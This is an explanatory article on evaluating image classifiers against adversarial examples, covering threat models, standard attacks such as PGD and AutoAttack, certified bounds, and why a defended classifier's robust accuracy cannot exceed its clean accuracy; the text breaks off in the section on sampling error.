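# Whether a defended classifier's robust accuracy is bounded by its clean accuracy

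## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and how they are measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled pictures. They do well on ordinary photographs but much worse on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, so that a person would still give it the original label but the classifier gives it a different one.

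In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. They tested it on GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. The pattern moved each pixel value up or down by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and no human viewer would notice the change. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" and the altered copy "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

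Researchers who propose a defence against such attacks usually report the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs and on attacked inputs. Both measures need exact definitions because researchers use "robust accuracy" for more than one quantity.

### The classifier and the threat model

The decision rule is the whole procedure that turns an input into an answer. It includes the network and anything around it, such as a filter on the input, a vote among several networks, or an option to refuse to answer. The defended classifier is the decision rule with the defence in place, and the undefended classifier is the original model without it. A defence can leave the network unchanged and only add a cleaning step, but that step is still part of the defended classifier because an attacker faces it in the deployed system.

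A threat model defines what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say it should specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is usually to cause any wrong label, though a targeted attack aims for a particular one. A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see its outputs. Capability is expressed as a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make to an input.

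A budget limits the size of an alteration, which is usually measured in one of two ways. One is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value in the picture. A digital image normally stores each pixel as three numbers (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number in the picture by up to 8. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A change of 8 is about 3% of the range and eight times the change in the panda picture.

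The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 limit therefore applies to all of the attacker's changes combined. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, have 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values in total. If each value runs from 0 to 1 and the ℓ2 limit is 0.5, the attacker can change one value by half its range and leave the rest alone, or change every value by about 0.009, which is a little over 2/255.

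Both budgets rest on the assumption that a change this small never alters the true label. They are also artificial, since real attackers don't have to stay within them. Carlini and colleagues concede this, but think a classifier that fails under these budgets will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too.

### Three accuracies

Take test images x with true labels y, a decision rule f, and a threat model that allows a set S of alterations δ.

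- Clean accuracy is the share of images for which f(x) = y.
- Robust accuracy is the share for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S.
- Accuracy under attack is the share for which f(A(x)) = y, where A is one particular attack, an algorithm that turns each image into a single altered copy.

Robust accuracy depends only on the classifier, the images and the threat model, whereas accuracy under attack also depends on the attack. A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Papers seldom distinguish the two measures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses "robust accuracy" to mean accuracy under a standardised attack when it describes how the field reports its results. A column headed "robust accuracy" is therefore best read as accuracy under attack unless the paper offers a proof.

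### Bounds from above and from below

Nobody can try every alteration. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 settings, so there can be as many as 17³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with about 3,780 digits. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying robustness is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Every known exact method can therefore take time that grows extremely fast with the size of the network. The same paper shows that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation to the smallest alteration that fools such a network, at least when size means the sum of all the changes. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), the defender's task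 of proving that a property holds for every allowed input is coNP-complete, even for ReLU networks four units wide. These results describe the worst case, and exact verifiers do settle some small networks, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench* (2020) that they do not scale to large ones.

Researchers therefore bound robust accuracy from above and below. Suppose an attack runs on 1,000 images and fools the classifier on 400 of them. Those 400 are not robust, because each has at least one allowed alteration that causes a wrong answer. The other 600 may include images that a stronger attack would have spoiled, but the experiment does not identify them, so robust accuracy is at most 60%. Accuracy under attack is always an upper bound on robust accuracy, provided the attack stays within the threat model, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound.

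A certificate works from the other side. It is a mathematical proof that, for one given image, no allowed alteration changes the answer. Fast provers work on a simplified version of the problem, and for that reason, as *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) explains, they can fail to certify images that are in fact robust. Certified accuracy, the share of images with a correct label and such a proof, is thus a lower bound:

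certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Papers on certified training often report both a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for instance, reports certified accuracy, which is the lower bound, and accuracy under a standard attack, which is the upper bound.

The lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy are occasionally close. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a handwritten-digit classifier whose developers had proved a lower bound of 93.32%. The classifier still labeled 93.96% of the test images correctly under attack, which gives an upper bound. The exact robust accuracy lies between these bounds, which differ by 0.64 points, or 64 images in a test set of 10,000. The developers' own paper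 had reported 96.38%, which the new attacks showed to be too high. However, proven lower bounds are often far below the true figure when certification was not part of training, which is why Croce and colleagues recorded only upper bounds in their benchmark.

### How the standard attacks work

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how badly the classifier does on the true label, and its gradient gives, for each value in the picture, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased.

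The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the panda example, computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

This is the worst alteration possible for a linear model such as logistic regression, but only a guess for a deep network, because the gradient changes along the way. Carlini and colleagues warn against any evaluation that relies on FGSM alone. Goodfellow and colleagues devised FGSM to demonstrate a point about linearity, and many defences that stop it fail against most other attacks.

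Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient at each. Whenever a step leaves the allowed set, the algorithm moves the picture back to the nearest allowed point, an operation written Π:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks would seldom do much better than PGD. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD needed a median of only three steps per image to fool a standard, undefended ImageNet model at 4/255, although some images took thousands.

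A researcher can still choose PGD's settings badly, especially the step size. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove those choices. It runs four attacks on each image. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest alteration that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with no random component. It found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

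On current models, the difference between a long PGD run and AutoAttack is smaller but has not gone away. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports clean accuracy and accuracy under both attacks at 4/255 for the same 1,000 ImageNet images. Swin-L, a large network, scores 79.7% clean, 63.9% under 100 steps of PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack. The smaller ResNet-101 scores 71.0%, 46.5% and 42.2%.

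### Defences, and attacks that take them into account

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Preprocessing filters or redraws the input before it reaches the network. Test-time correction runs an extra computation, typically an optimisation, on each input to undo the attacker's change or adjust the model before classification. Detection flags suspicious inputs, and the system may then leave them unlabelled. Randomisation makes the decision rule random, for example by adding noise, so the same input can receive different labels on different runs.

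Adversarial training has the longest record. Goodfellow and colleagues used its first practical form to cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists three approaches that have proved resilient: adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing, which takes the most likely answer under random noise. NIST adds that adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy.

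How much an attack reveals about any of these defences depends on whether its designer took the defence into account. If the defence is a filter in front of an unchanged network, an oblivious attack computes its alteration against the network alone and then submits the result to the filtered system. An adaptive attack targets the filter and the network together, for example by computing gradients through both, or by approximating the filter where it has no usable gradient. Both attacks give valid upper bounds on the defended classifier's robust accuracy, but the oblivious bound can be too loose to be useful, because the filter only has to disrupt an alteration that was not designed to survive it. Carlini and colleagues call success against an oblivious attacker "an absolute bare-minimum". They reason from Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that designers should assume the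 attacker knows how the system works and keep secret only what is easy to replace, such as a key or a fresh random draw.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up for robust image classifiers. Its maintainers test each model with AutoAttack, a standard attack that isn't adapted to individual defences, at fixed budgets of 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. If another attack does better against a model, they list the lower figure too. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the leaderboard's standard tool, and Bunzel counted 186 adversarially trained models on it in 2026. The rules exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, have a random component, or run an optimisation loop on each input, because standard attacks tend to fail on these even when they are no more robust. Many preprocessing,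 randomised and test-time defences therefore have no entry, and readers can judge them only by judging the attacks used in their own papers.

### Ten images and two attacks

In this invented example, a classifier labels ten images, first unaltered and then after each of two attacks. The last column uses worst-case scoring, which counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly unaltered and under every attack tried.

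| Image | Unaltered | After attack A | After attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 6 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 7 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
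| 10 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% | 60% | 30% |

Clean accuracy is 80%. A paper would report 60% if it used only attack B, and 50% if it used both attacks and reported the lower accuracy. But the attacks succeed on different images, and an attacker can choose whichever works on each image, so robust accuracy is at most 30%. If a prover then certified images 1 and 2 but could not certify image 3, robust accuracy would be either 20% or 30%. The classifier gets image 10 wrong until attack B happens to push it to the right label, so that image counts as correct under attack B but not under worst-case scoring.

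Real attacks usually overlap more than these two. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring image by image, but observe that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined figure. Relying on one attack is still risky, because the evaluator may not know which is strongest. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 79.28%. Its accuracy under FAB was also 79.28%, so FAB had not fooled it on a single image. Square Attack lowered its accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%. The defence's own paper had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%.

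Some papers report an attack success rate instead of an accuracy. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) defines it as the share of images on which the attack changes the classifier's answer. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives accuracy under attack only when clean accuracy is 100%. In the table, attack A changes the answer on images 6, 7 and 8. If the wrong answers on images 9 and 10 stay the same, the success rate is 30%, but accuracy under attack A is 50%, not 70%.

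## Why robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and what the proof assumes

An attacker who can alter an image is normally also allowed to leave it unchanged. A classifier is robust on that image only if it correctly classifies every version the attacker could submit, including the original.

The attacker can replace a picture x with any picture in the set S(x), which consists of x + δ for every allowed alteration δ. An ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget always allows δ = 0, so S(x) contains x itself. The proof then takes three steps.

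1. Suppose an image x with true label y counts towards robust accuracy. Then f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).
2. Since x is in S(x), f(x) = y.
3. So x counts towards clean accuracy as well.

Every image in the robust count is therefore also in the clean count, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The argument does not depend on the network, the training method or the size of ε. Because it applies to each image separately, the bound holds exactly on any finite test set, with no allowance for sampling error.

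Some papers define robustness in a way that guarantees the bound. Doldo and colleagues call an image robust only if the classifier labels the original correctly and keeps that label under every allowed alteration. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also requires the correct label on x and on every image within distance ε of it. Croce and colleagues don't mention the original separately, but their definition still covers it whenever the allowed set includes the zero perturbation.

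### The exact gap

An image that counts towards clean accuracy but not robust accuracy is one that the classifier gets right until some allowed alteration makes it wrong. Hence:

clean accuracy − robust accuracy = share of images labelled correctly that an allowed alteration can flip

In the ten-image example above, clean accuracy was 80% and the two attacks together flipped images 4 to 8. The gap between clean and robust accuracy is therefore at least 50 points, and it would be 60 if a stronger attack also flipped image 3.

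Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, state the same fact in terms of errors. They consider a classifier with two labels, which computes a score and answers according to its sign. Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy, and robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where the score changes sign. Then:

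robust error = natural error + boundary error

Robust error equals natural error plus boundary error. Boundary error cannot be negative, so robust error is at least as large as natural error, and the two are equal when ε = 0. The identity still holds with more than two labels if boundary error is defined as the share of all images that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of an image it labels differently.

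Zhang and colleagues used this split to design TRADES, a form of adversarial training with one term in its loss for each kind of error. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the TRADES model for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and measured 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under attack. The model's natural error was therefore 15.08%, and its boundary error was at least 31.84%. At least two thirds of its robust error came from images that it labels correctly when they are unperturbed.

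Current models are also far below the bound. The robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel surveyed at 8/255 have clean accuracies of 82–94% and score 27–64% under AutoAttack, so the gap is at least 18 points for every model. If a paper reports nearly equal clean and robust accuracies at this budget, its gap is much smaller than that of any model in the survey.

The bound compares the robust and clean accuracy of a single classifier, whereas the trade-off in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper concerns the choice between classifiers. They illustrate the trade-off with a toy problem in which the input is a number between 0 and 1. They cut this interval into stripes of width ε and label the stripes negative and positive in turn. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 0%, because every point is within ε of the next stripe. A classifier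 that always predicts "positive" scores 50% on both, so the most accurate classifier on this problem isn't the most robust one. The bound holds for both classifiers, with a gap of 100 points for the first and no gap for the second. The bound alone does not imply that making a classifier more robust will reduce its clean accuracy.

### Larger budgets

The same reasoning applies to any two budgets. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so if the classifier labels an image correctly under every change allowed at 8/255, it also does so at 4/255. Robust accuracy therefore never rises as ε grows. Clean accuracy is robust accuracy at ε = 0, so the original bound is a special case.

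Each image has a distance r, the size of the smallest alteration that makes the classifier wrong, with r = 0 if the classifier is wrong already. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with r greater than ε, so it can stay level or fall as ε grows, but it cannot rise. Suppose five images have distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 20, in units of 1/255. Clean accuracy is 80%, and robust accuracy is 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255.

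Measured robust accuracy sometimes rises as the allowed alteration size grows, because an attack searching a larger set can miss an alteration it found in a smaller one. Carlini and colleagues treat this as a sign that the attack is probably flawed. The evaluator can at least repair the curve by carrying results over, since an alteration that succeeds at 4/255 also succeeds at 8/255. Attacks that look for the smallest successful alteration avoid the problem by estimating r for each image in one run. The evaluator then sorts the images by r to get the whole curve.

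Containment also orders robust accuracy under some different threat models. An alteration with an ℓ2 size of at most 0.5 cannot change any single value by more than 0.5, so robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is never higher than under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The two usual CIFAR-10 budgets, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, cannot be ordered this way because neither contains the other. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget, and changing one value by 0.5 exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) applies the same idea to attackers who overwrite a small region of the image. A proof that covers every square patch of a given size also covers any other shape that fits inside such a square.

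### The ceiling at half the pixel range

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.5. Every value is then within 0.5 of the midpoint, so an attacker can turn every test image into the same plain grey picture. A deterministic classifier gives that picture one label, so it can be robust only on images that belong to that class. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most the largest class's share of the test set.

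The CIFAR-10 test set has ten classes of equal size, so the ceiling is 10%. Carlini and colleagues describe the limit as random guessing, which is right when the classes are equal. But if 90% of the scans in a collection show healthy tissue, a classifier that always answers "healthy" has a robust accuracy of 90% at every budget. An 8-bit file has no value exactly halfway between 0 and 255, so an attacker who must save the picture in that format needs a budget of 128/255, or about 0.502.

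Some published results exceed this ceiling. The paper on a defence called Sabre reports an accuracy of about 93% at ε = 0.5, which Carlini (2024) lists as mathematically impossible in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*. In practice, accuracy should collapse well before 0.5. Carlini and colleagues note that most CIFAR-10 pictures are already unrecognisable at 0.2, although people can often still read a handwritten digit at 0.3. They also give an ℓ2 limit for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The median distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit is less than 9, so nobody can credibly claim that fooling a defence typically takes a larger change than that.

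### One classifier, one test set, one way of scoring

The proof assumes that robust and clean accuracy are measured for the same decision rule, on the same images, and with the same criterion for correctness. If any of these differs, robust accuracy can exceed clean accuracy without contradicting the proof.

The proof assumes that both accuracies are measured for the same decision rule. Suppose a network was trained on blurred pictures and labels only six of ten sharp ones correctly. With a blurring filter in front, it labels nine correctly, and eight of those stay correct under every allowed alteration. The defended classifier therefore has 90% clean accuracy and 80% robust accuracy. If a paper compares that 80% with the undefended network's 60% clean accuracy, the bound appears to fail only because the two figures belong to different classifiers.

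The choice of images can also make robust accuracy appear to exceed clean accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten images correctly, the evaluator attacks only those eight, and seven are still labelled correctly under every attack. Robust accuracy is then 87.5% on the eight attacked images, while clean accuracy is 80% on all ten. Over all ten images, robust accuracy is 70%. Evaluators have a reason to leave out images that were misclassified from the start, because, as Djilani and colleagues point out, robust accuracy reflects a model's initial performance as much as its intrinsic robustness. But the 87.5% should then be compared with clean accuracy on the same eight images, which is 100%. Carlini and colleagues observe that papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly labelled input, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses.

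Scoring rules also vary. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three in use, which compare the classifier's answer on the altered input with different things. The striped problem shows how much the choice of rule matters.

| Scoring rule | The answer on the altered input must match | Robust accuracy, following the stripes (100% clean) | Robust accuracy, always "positive" (50% clean) |
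|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | the answer on the original input | 0% | 100% |
| Corrupted instance | the true label of the original input | 0% | 50% |
| Error region | the true label of the altered input | 100% | 0% |

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy under the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions, because an attacker who leaves the input alone succeeds exactly when the classifier is already wrong. The bound can fail under the prediction-change definition, which measures only whether the classifier's answer changes. A classifier that always answers "positive" is 100% robust by that definition, even if it is only 50% accurate. Robust accuracy is usually defined by corrupted instance. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains that error region is typically impossible to measure because nobody has labelled the altered inputs.

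Diochnos and colleagues note that the three definitions of a successful attack agree if the classifier is right on every original input and small alterations never change the true label. Otherwise they can give very different results. In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of bits, and both the true rule and the classifier answer "yes" only when certain bits are all 1. If the classifier checks 50 bits and the true rule checks 5, an attacker must be allowed to change up to 50 bits to be sure of succeeding on every input under the prediction change or corrupted instance definition. Under the error region definition, 6 are enough.

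A classifier that may refuse to answer needs a further rule for scoring refusals, and the bound requires the same rule in both figures.

### A single attack is not the worst case

Accuracy under attack is never lower than robust accuracy, but it has no fixed relation to clean accuracy, because an attack can also turn a wrong answer into a right one:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy − share lost + share gained

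The share lost is the share of images whose classification changes from right to wrong, and the share gained is the share whose classification changes from wrong to right. In the ten-image example, attack B caused errors on images 4, 5 and 8 and accidentally corrected the error on image 10, so accuracy fell from 80% to 80% − 30% + 10% = 60%.

A classifier scores better under attack than without it when the attack corrects more of its errors than it causes. This can happen when the attack was computed against a different model, when it follows misleading gradients, or when its changes to the images carry information about the true label. For example, if clean accuracy is 60% and an attack causes a loss of 10 points and a gain of 30, accuracy under attack is 80%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because 80% is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, though a loose one. The original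 images give a tighter bound of 60%.

A reader can tighten such a figure without any new experiment. Robust accuracy is at most clean accuracy minus the share lost, which is 50% here. If the paper gives only the two accuracies, the smaller of them is still an upper bound, so robust accuracy is at most 60%. The chain of inequalities from the previous section becomes:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ the smaller of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack

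### Threat models that force a change

FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget and doesn't submit the original image. The bound on robust accuracy still holds because the threat model allows the original image. Some threat models, however, require the attacker to change the image.

Patch attacks come in both kinds. In the threat model of *CertMask* (2025), a certified defence, the attacker chooses a rectangle of known size anywhere in the picture and fills it with any content:

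x′ = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x

Here r is a mask that equals 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside it, z is the new content, and ⊙ means multiplication value by value. If the attacker chooses z = x, the formula returns the original picture, so S(x) contains x and the bound applies.

Step 2 of the proof fails if the attacker has to use one particular printed sticker and can choose only where it goes, because with z fixed, the original image is no longer in S(x). A classifier trained entirely on pictures with this sticker might label six of ten test images correctly without the sticker and nine correctly wherever the sticker goes. Its clean accuracy would be 60% and its robust accuracy 90%, with no error in either measurement. Robust accuracy can also exceed clean accuracy if the rules require an alteration of exactly size ε, or if every attacked picture has to pass through a printer and a camera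 while the clean ones do not.

Benchmarks for common corruptions, such as blur or fog, also change every picture. Croce and colleagues score classifiers on these by averaging accuracy over corruption types and severities, with no attacker choosing the worst one. This average need not stay below clean accuracy. For example, a classifier trained mostly on foggy photographs could well do better in fog.

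A more general bound holds whenever there is an attacker. For any rule that picks one allowed picture for each image, robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on the picked pictures, because robust accuracy counts an image only if the classifier gets every allowed picture right. Clean accuracy is the special case where the rule leaves each image unchanged. For the mandatory sticker, the rule could put the sticker in the top left corner every time, or in a random position. Accuracy on those pictures is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, and a paper with such a threat model should report it as a baseline beside clean accuracy.

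### Worst-case scoring

Under worst-case scoring, an image that the classifier gets wrong unaltered never counts as correct, so the reported robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, whatever the attack or threat model. In the sticker example, the classifier's robust accuracy drops from 90% to at most 60%, its clean accuracy. However, the new figure applies to a slightly different threat model, in which the attacker may also leave the sticker off.

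AutoAttack first records which original images the classifier labels correctly. It runs the first attack on those images and passes only the ones the classifier still labels correctly to the next attack. Removed images are never added back, so the robust accuracy it reports is at most the clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy scored in this way would be at most clean accuracy even if every attack had a bug and did nothing, so obeying the bound is no evidence that the attacks were any good. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 93.52%. One of their two versions of PGD left it with 89.48% robust accuracy, which satisfies the bound, but the other reduced it to 0%. For a digit classifier with 98.86% clean accuracy, the developers had reported a robust accuracy of 64.25%, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0%.

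Worst-case scoring can hide a sign that an attack is faulty. In the example where an attack lost 10 points and gained 30, the raw accuracy was 80% against a clean accuracy of 60%, which shows that something is wrong with the attack. The worst-case accuracy in the same experiment was 50%, which looks normal. Evaluators who report each attack's raw accuracy next to the worst-case figure give readers both the tighter bound and the warning.

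## Checking that both figures describe the same classifier and the same inputs

If a paper reports 84% clean accuracy and 86% robust accuracy, a reader should check that both figures describe the same classifier, images and scoring rule before looking for a fault in the attacks. The 84% may describe the original model and the 86% the defended one, or the 86% may come from a sample of 1,000 images that happened to be easy.

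### Which clean accuracy sets the limit

Every defence involves two clean accuracies, one for the undefended classifier and one for the defended classifier. The drop from undefended clean accuracy to defended robust accuracy therefore has two parts:

undefended clean − defended robust = (undefended clean − defended clean) + (defended clean − defended robust)

The first bracket is the clean accuracy lost by adding the defence. The second is the accuracy an attacker can still remove with the defence in place, and the bound means only that this second loss cannot be negative. A defence can raise clean accuracy, making the first bracket negative, because it may bring more training data, a larger network or a filter that happens to suit the images. No theorem caps the defended classifier's robust accuracy at the undefended model's clean accuracy. For example, an undefended model that guesses among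 ten equally common classes is right about 10% of the time, and a competent defended network can easily beat that under attack.

Bunzel lists the MeanSparse defence at 95.51% clean accuracy and 87.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A similar network with no defence has 95.34% clean accuracy, 0.17 points lower than the defended network. Attacks within the budget can reduce the defended network's accuracy by at least 8.23 points from its own clean accuracy, or at least 8.06 points from the undefended network's. Readers need to know which of these differences a table reports. Published tables for some defences of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, mix the two clean accuracies as reference points, as a later section explains.

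### The trade principle

By contrast, Shu, Xia and colleagues (2020) write in *Omni* that a defence is "mathematically required to lose predictive accuracy", and call this the trade principle.

Omni is a defence for programs that detect malware and network intrusions. Shu and colleagues train a large pool of networks with different settings and assume that the attacker will target the most accurate one. They then build a weighted vote from other networks in the pool that are nearly as accurate but have very different settings, hoping that inputs altered to fool the target will not fool them. They ran six attacks on each of five datasets. In all 30 cases, the vote's accuracy under attack was 1.6 to 47 points lower than the target's clean accuracy.

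To explain the pattern they cite a theorem by Khasawneh and colleagues about an attacker who tries to build a copy of an ensemble. The theorem limits the copy's error to twice the error rate of the ensemble's worst member:

error of the attacker's copy ≤ 2 × maxᵢ e(Hᵢ)

If the worst member is wrong on 5% of inputs, the copy's error is at most 10%. Less accurate members raise this limit, so a defender who relies on the classifier being hard to copy has some reason to accept them.

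The trade principle does not follow from the inequality. The inequality contains neither the ensemble's accuracy under attack nor the undefended model's clean accuracy, so it cannot show that one is lower than the other. It is also only an upper limit, so an attacker may still make a near-perfect copy of an ensemble with inaccurate members. An attacker who already has the parameters doesn't need a copy. At most, the theorem suggests a drawback for defences that rely on inaccurate members for protection.

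Mathematically, Omni's robust accuracy cannot exceed Omni's own clean accuracy. But the results tables in Shu and colleagues give clean accuracy only for the target network, which isn't part of the vote. On one set of intrusion data, the target scores 84.82% clean and Omni scores 83.22% under an attack called DeepFool. If Omni's own clean accuracy is 83.5%, DeepFool lowered it by only about 0.3 points, but if it is 88%, the drop was nearly five points. Comparing a vote with one of its own members raises the same difficulty, which a later section discusses.

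### What adversarial training costs in practice

Adversarially trained models nearly always lose clean accuracy, although no theorem requires it. Papers rarely report the undefended model's clean accuracy, which would show how much was lost. Bunzel's VanillaBench (July 2026) provides this figure for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench tracks ("vanilla" means a model with no adversarial training).

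The size of the loss in clean accuracy depends on which ordinary classifiers the robust models are compared with. Bunzel took three reference values from public leaderboards of ordinary classifiers: the best result, the median, and the median of the ten best. He did this with and without models that used extra training data. He also compared each robust model with the best ordinary model up to its year of publication, and with an ordinary model of the same architecture (network design). The table gives mean differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.

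| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Against the best ordinary model | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

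The matched comparison comes closest to measuring the accuracy lost by adding the defence, because the other references also reflect differences between network designs. It is still approximate, because Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture in only 90 cases and used a related network in 94 more. He also took the baselines from papers and public model collections and did not rerun the models under one protocol.

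A few robust models beat their matched baselines. Bunzel counts two, with margins of 0.40 points in the ℓ2 track and 0.39 points on ImageNet, but the MeanSparse model above is a third, at 0.17 points. Both ℓ2 baselines come from a related network. The ImageNet baselines match exactly, but Bunzel used the original training recipe for them, not the improved one now available. Baseline errors can be far larger than these margins. One robust model appeared to beat its baseline by 21.08 points until Bunzel corrected the baseline figure for that architecture to 93.02%.

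These exceptions concern clean accuracy, and robust accuracy is much further from the undefended figure. In every track, the most robust model's accuracy under AutoAttack is at least eight points below the median matched baseline. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that model scores 93.6% clean and 75.28% under attack. (The 75.28% is above the 27–64% range quoted earlier, which comes from a chart caption in the same survey.) A paper that reports robust accuracy above the undefended model's clean accuracy doesn't break the bound, but its result is well beyond anything adversarial training has achieved on the leaderboard.

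### Converting attack success rates

The two figures may be scored differently even when they describe the same classifier. If a paper reports robust accuracy only on the images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, multiplying that figure by clean accuracy gives robust accuracy over the whole test set.

Attack success rates need more care because the same rate can mean different things. Suppose clean accuracy is 85% and a paper reports a success rate of 30%.

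| What the 30% counts | Accuracy under worst-case scoring |
|---|---|
| Errors caused, as a share of images first labelled correctly | 85% × 70% = 59.5% |
| Errors caused, as a share of all images | 85% − 30% = 55% |
| Changed answers of any kind, as a share of all images | between 55% and 70% |

The last row gives a range because the classifier was already wrong on 15% of the images. If the attack changed its answers on all of those, they make up half of the 30%, and the attack caused new errors on only 15% of the test set. If it changed none of those answers, it caused new errors on 30%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% gives 70%, the most favourable of these results.

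Djilani and colleagues list a defended ResNet-50, a mid-sized ImageNet network, with an AutoAttack success rate of 43.84% and a robust accuracy of 34.96%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% would give a robust accuracy of 56.16%, well above the published figure. The two published figures are consistent if the attack ran only on images that the network first labelled correctly and clean accuracy was about 62%, since 62.25% × 56.16% is 34.96%. But the formula in their paper counts changed answers over all images, so a stated definition does not always settle how the researchers computed a rate.

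### Sampling error

Strong attacks are slow, so researchers sometimes run them on only part of the test set. Croce and Hein used the whole test set for all but one of the randomised defences they attacked, and 1,000 images for the other because it needed so much computation. A paper may then report robust accuracy on 1,000 images beside clean accuracy on 10,000.

The standard error measures how far a sample's accuracy typically strays from the accuracy on the population it came from. For accuracy p on n randomly chosen images it is

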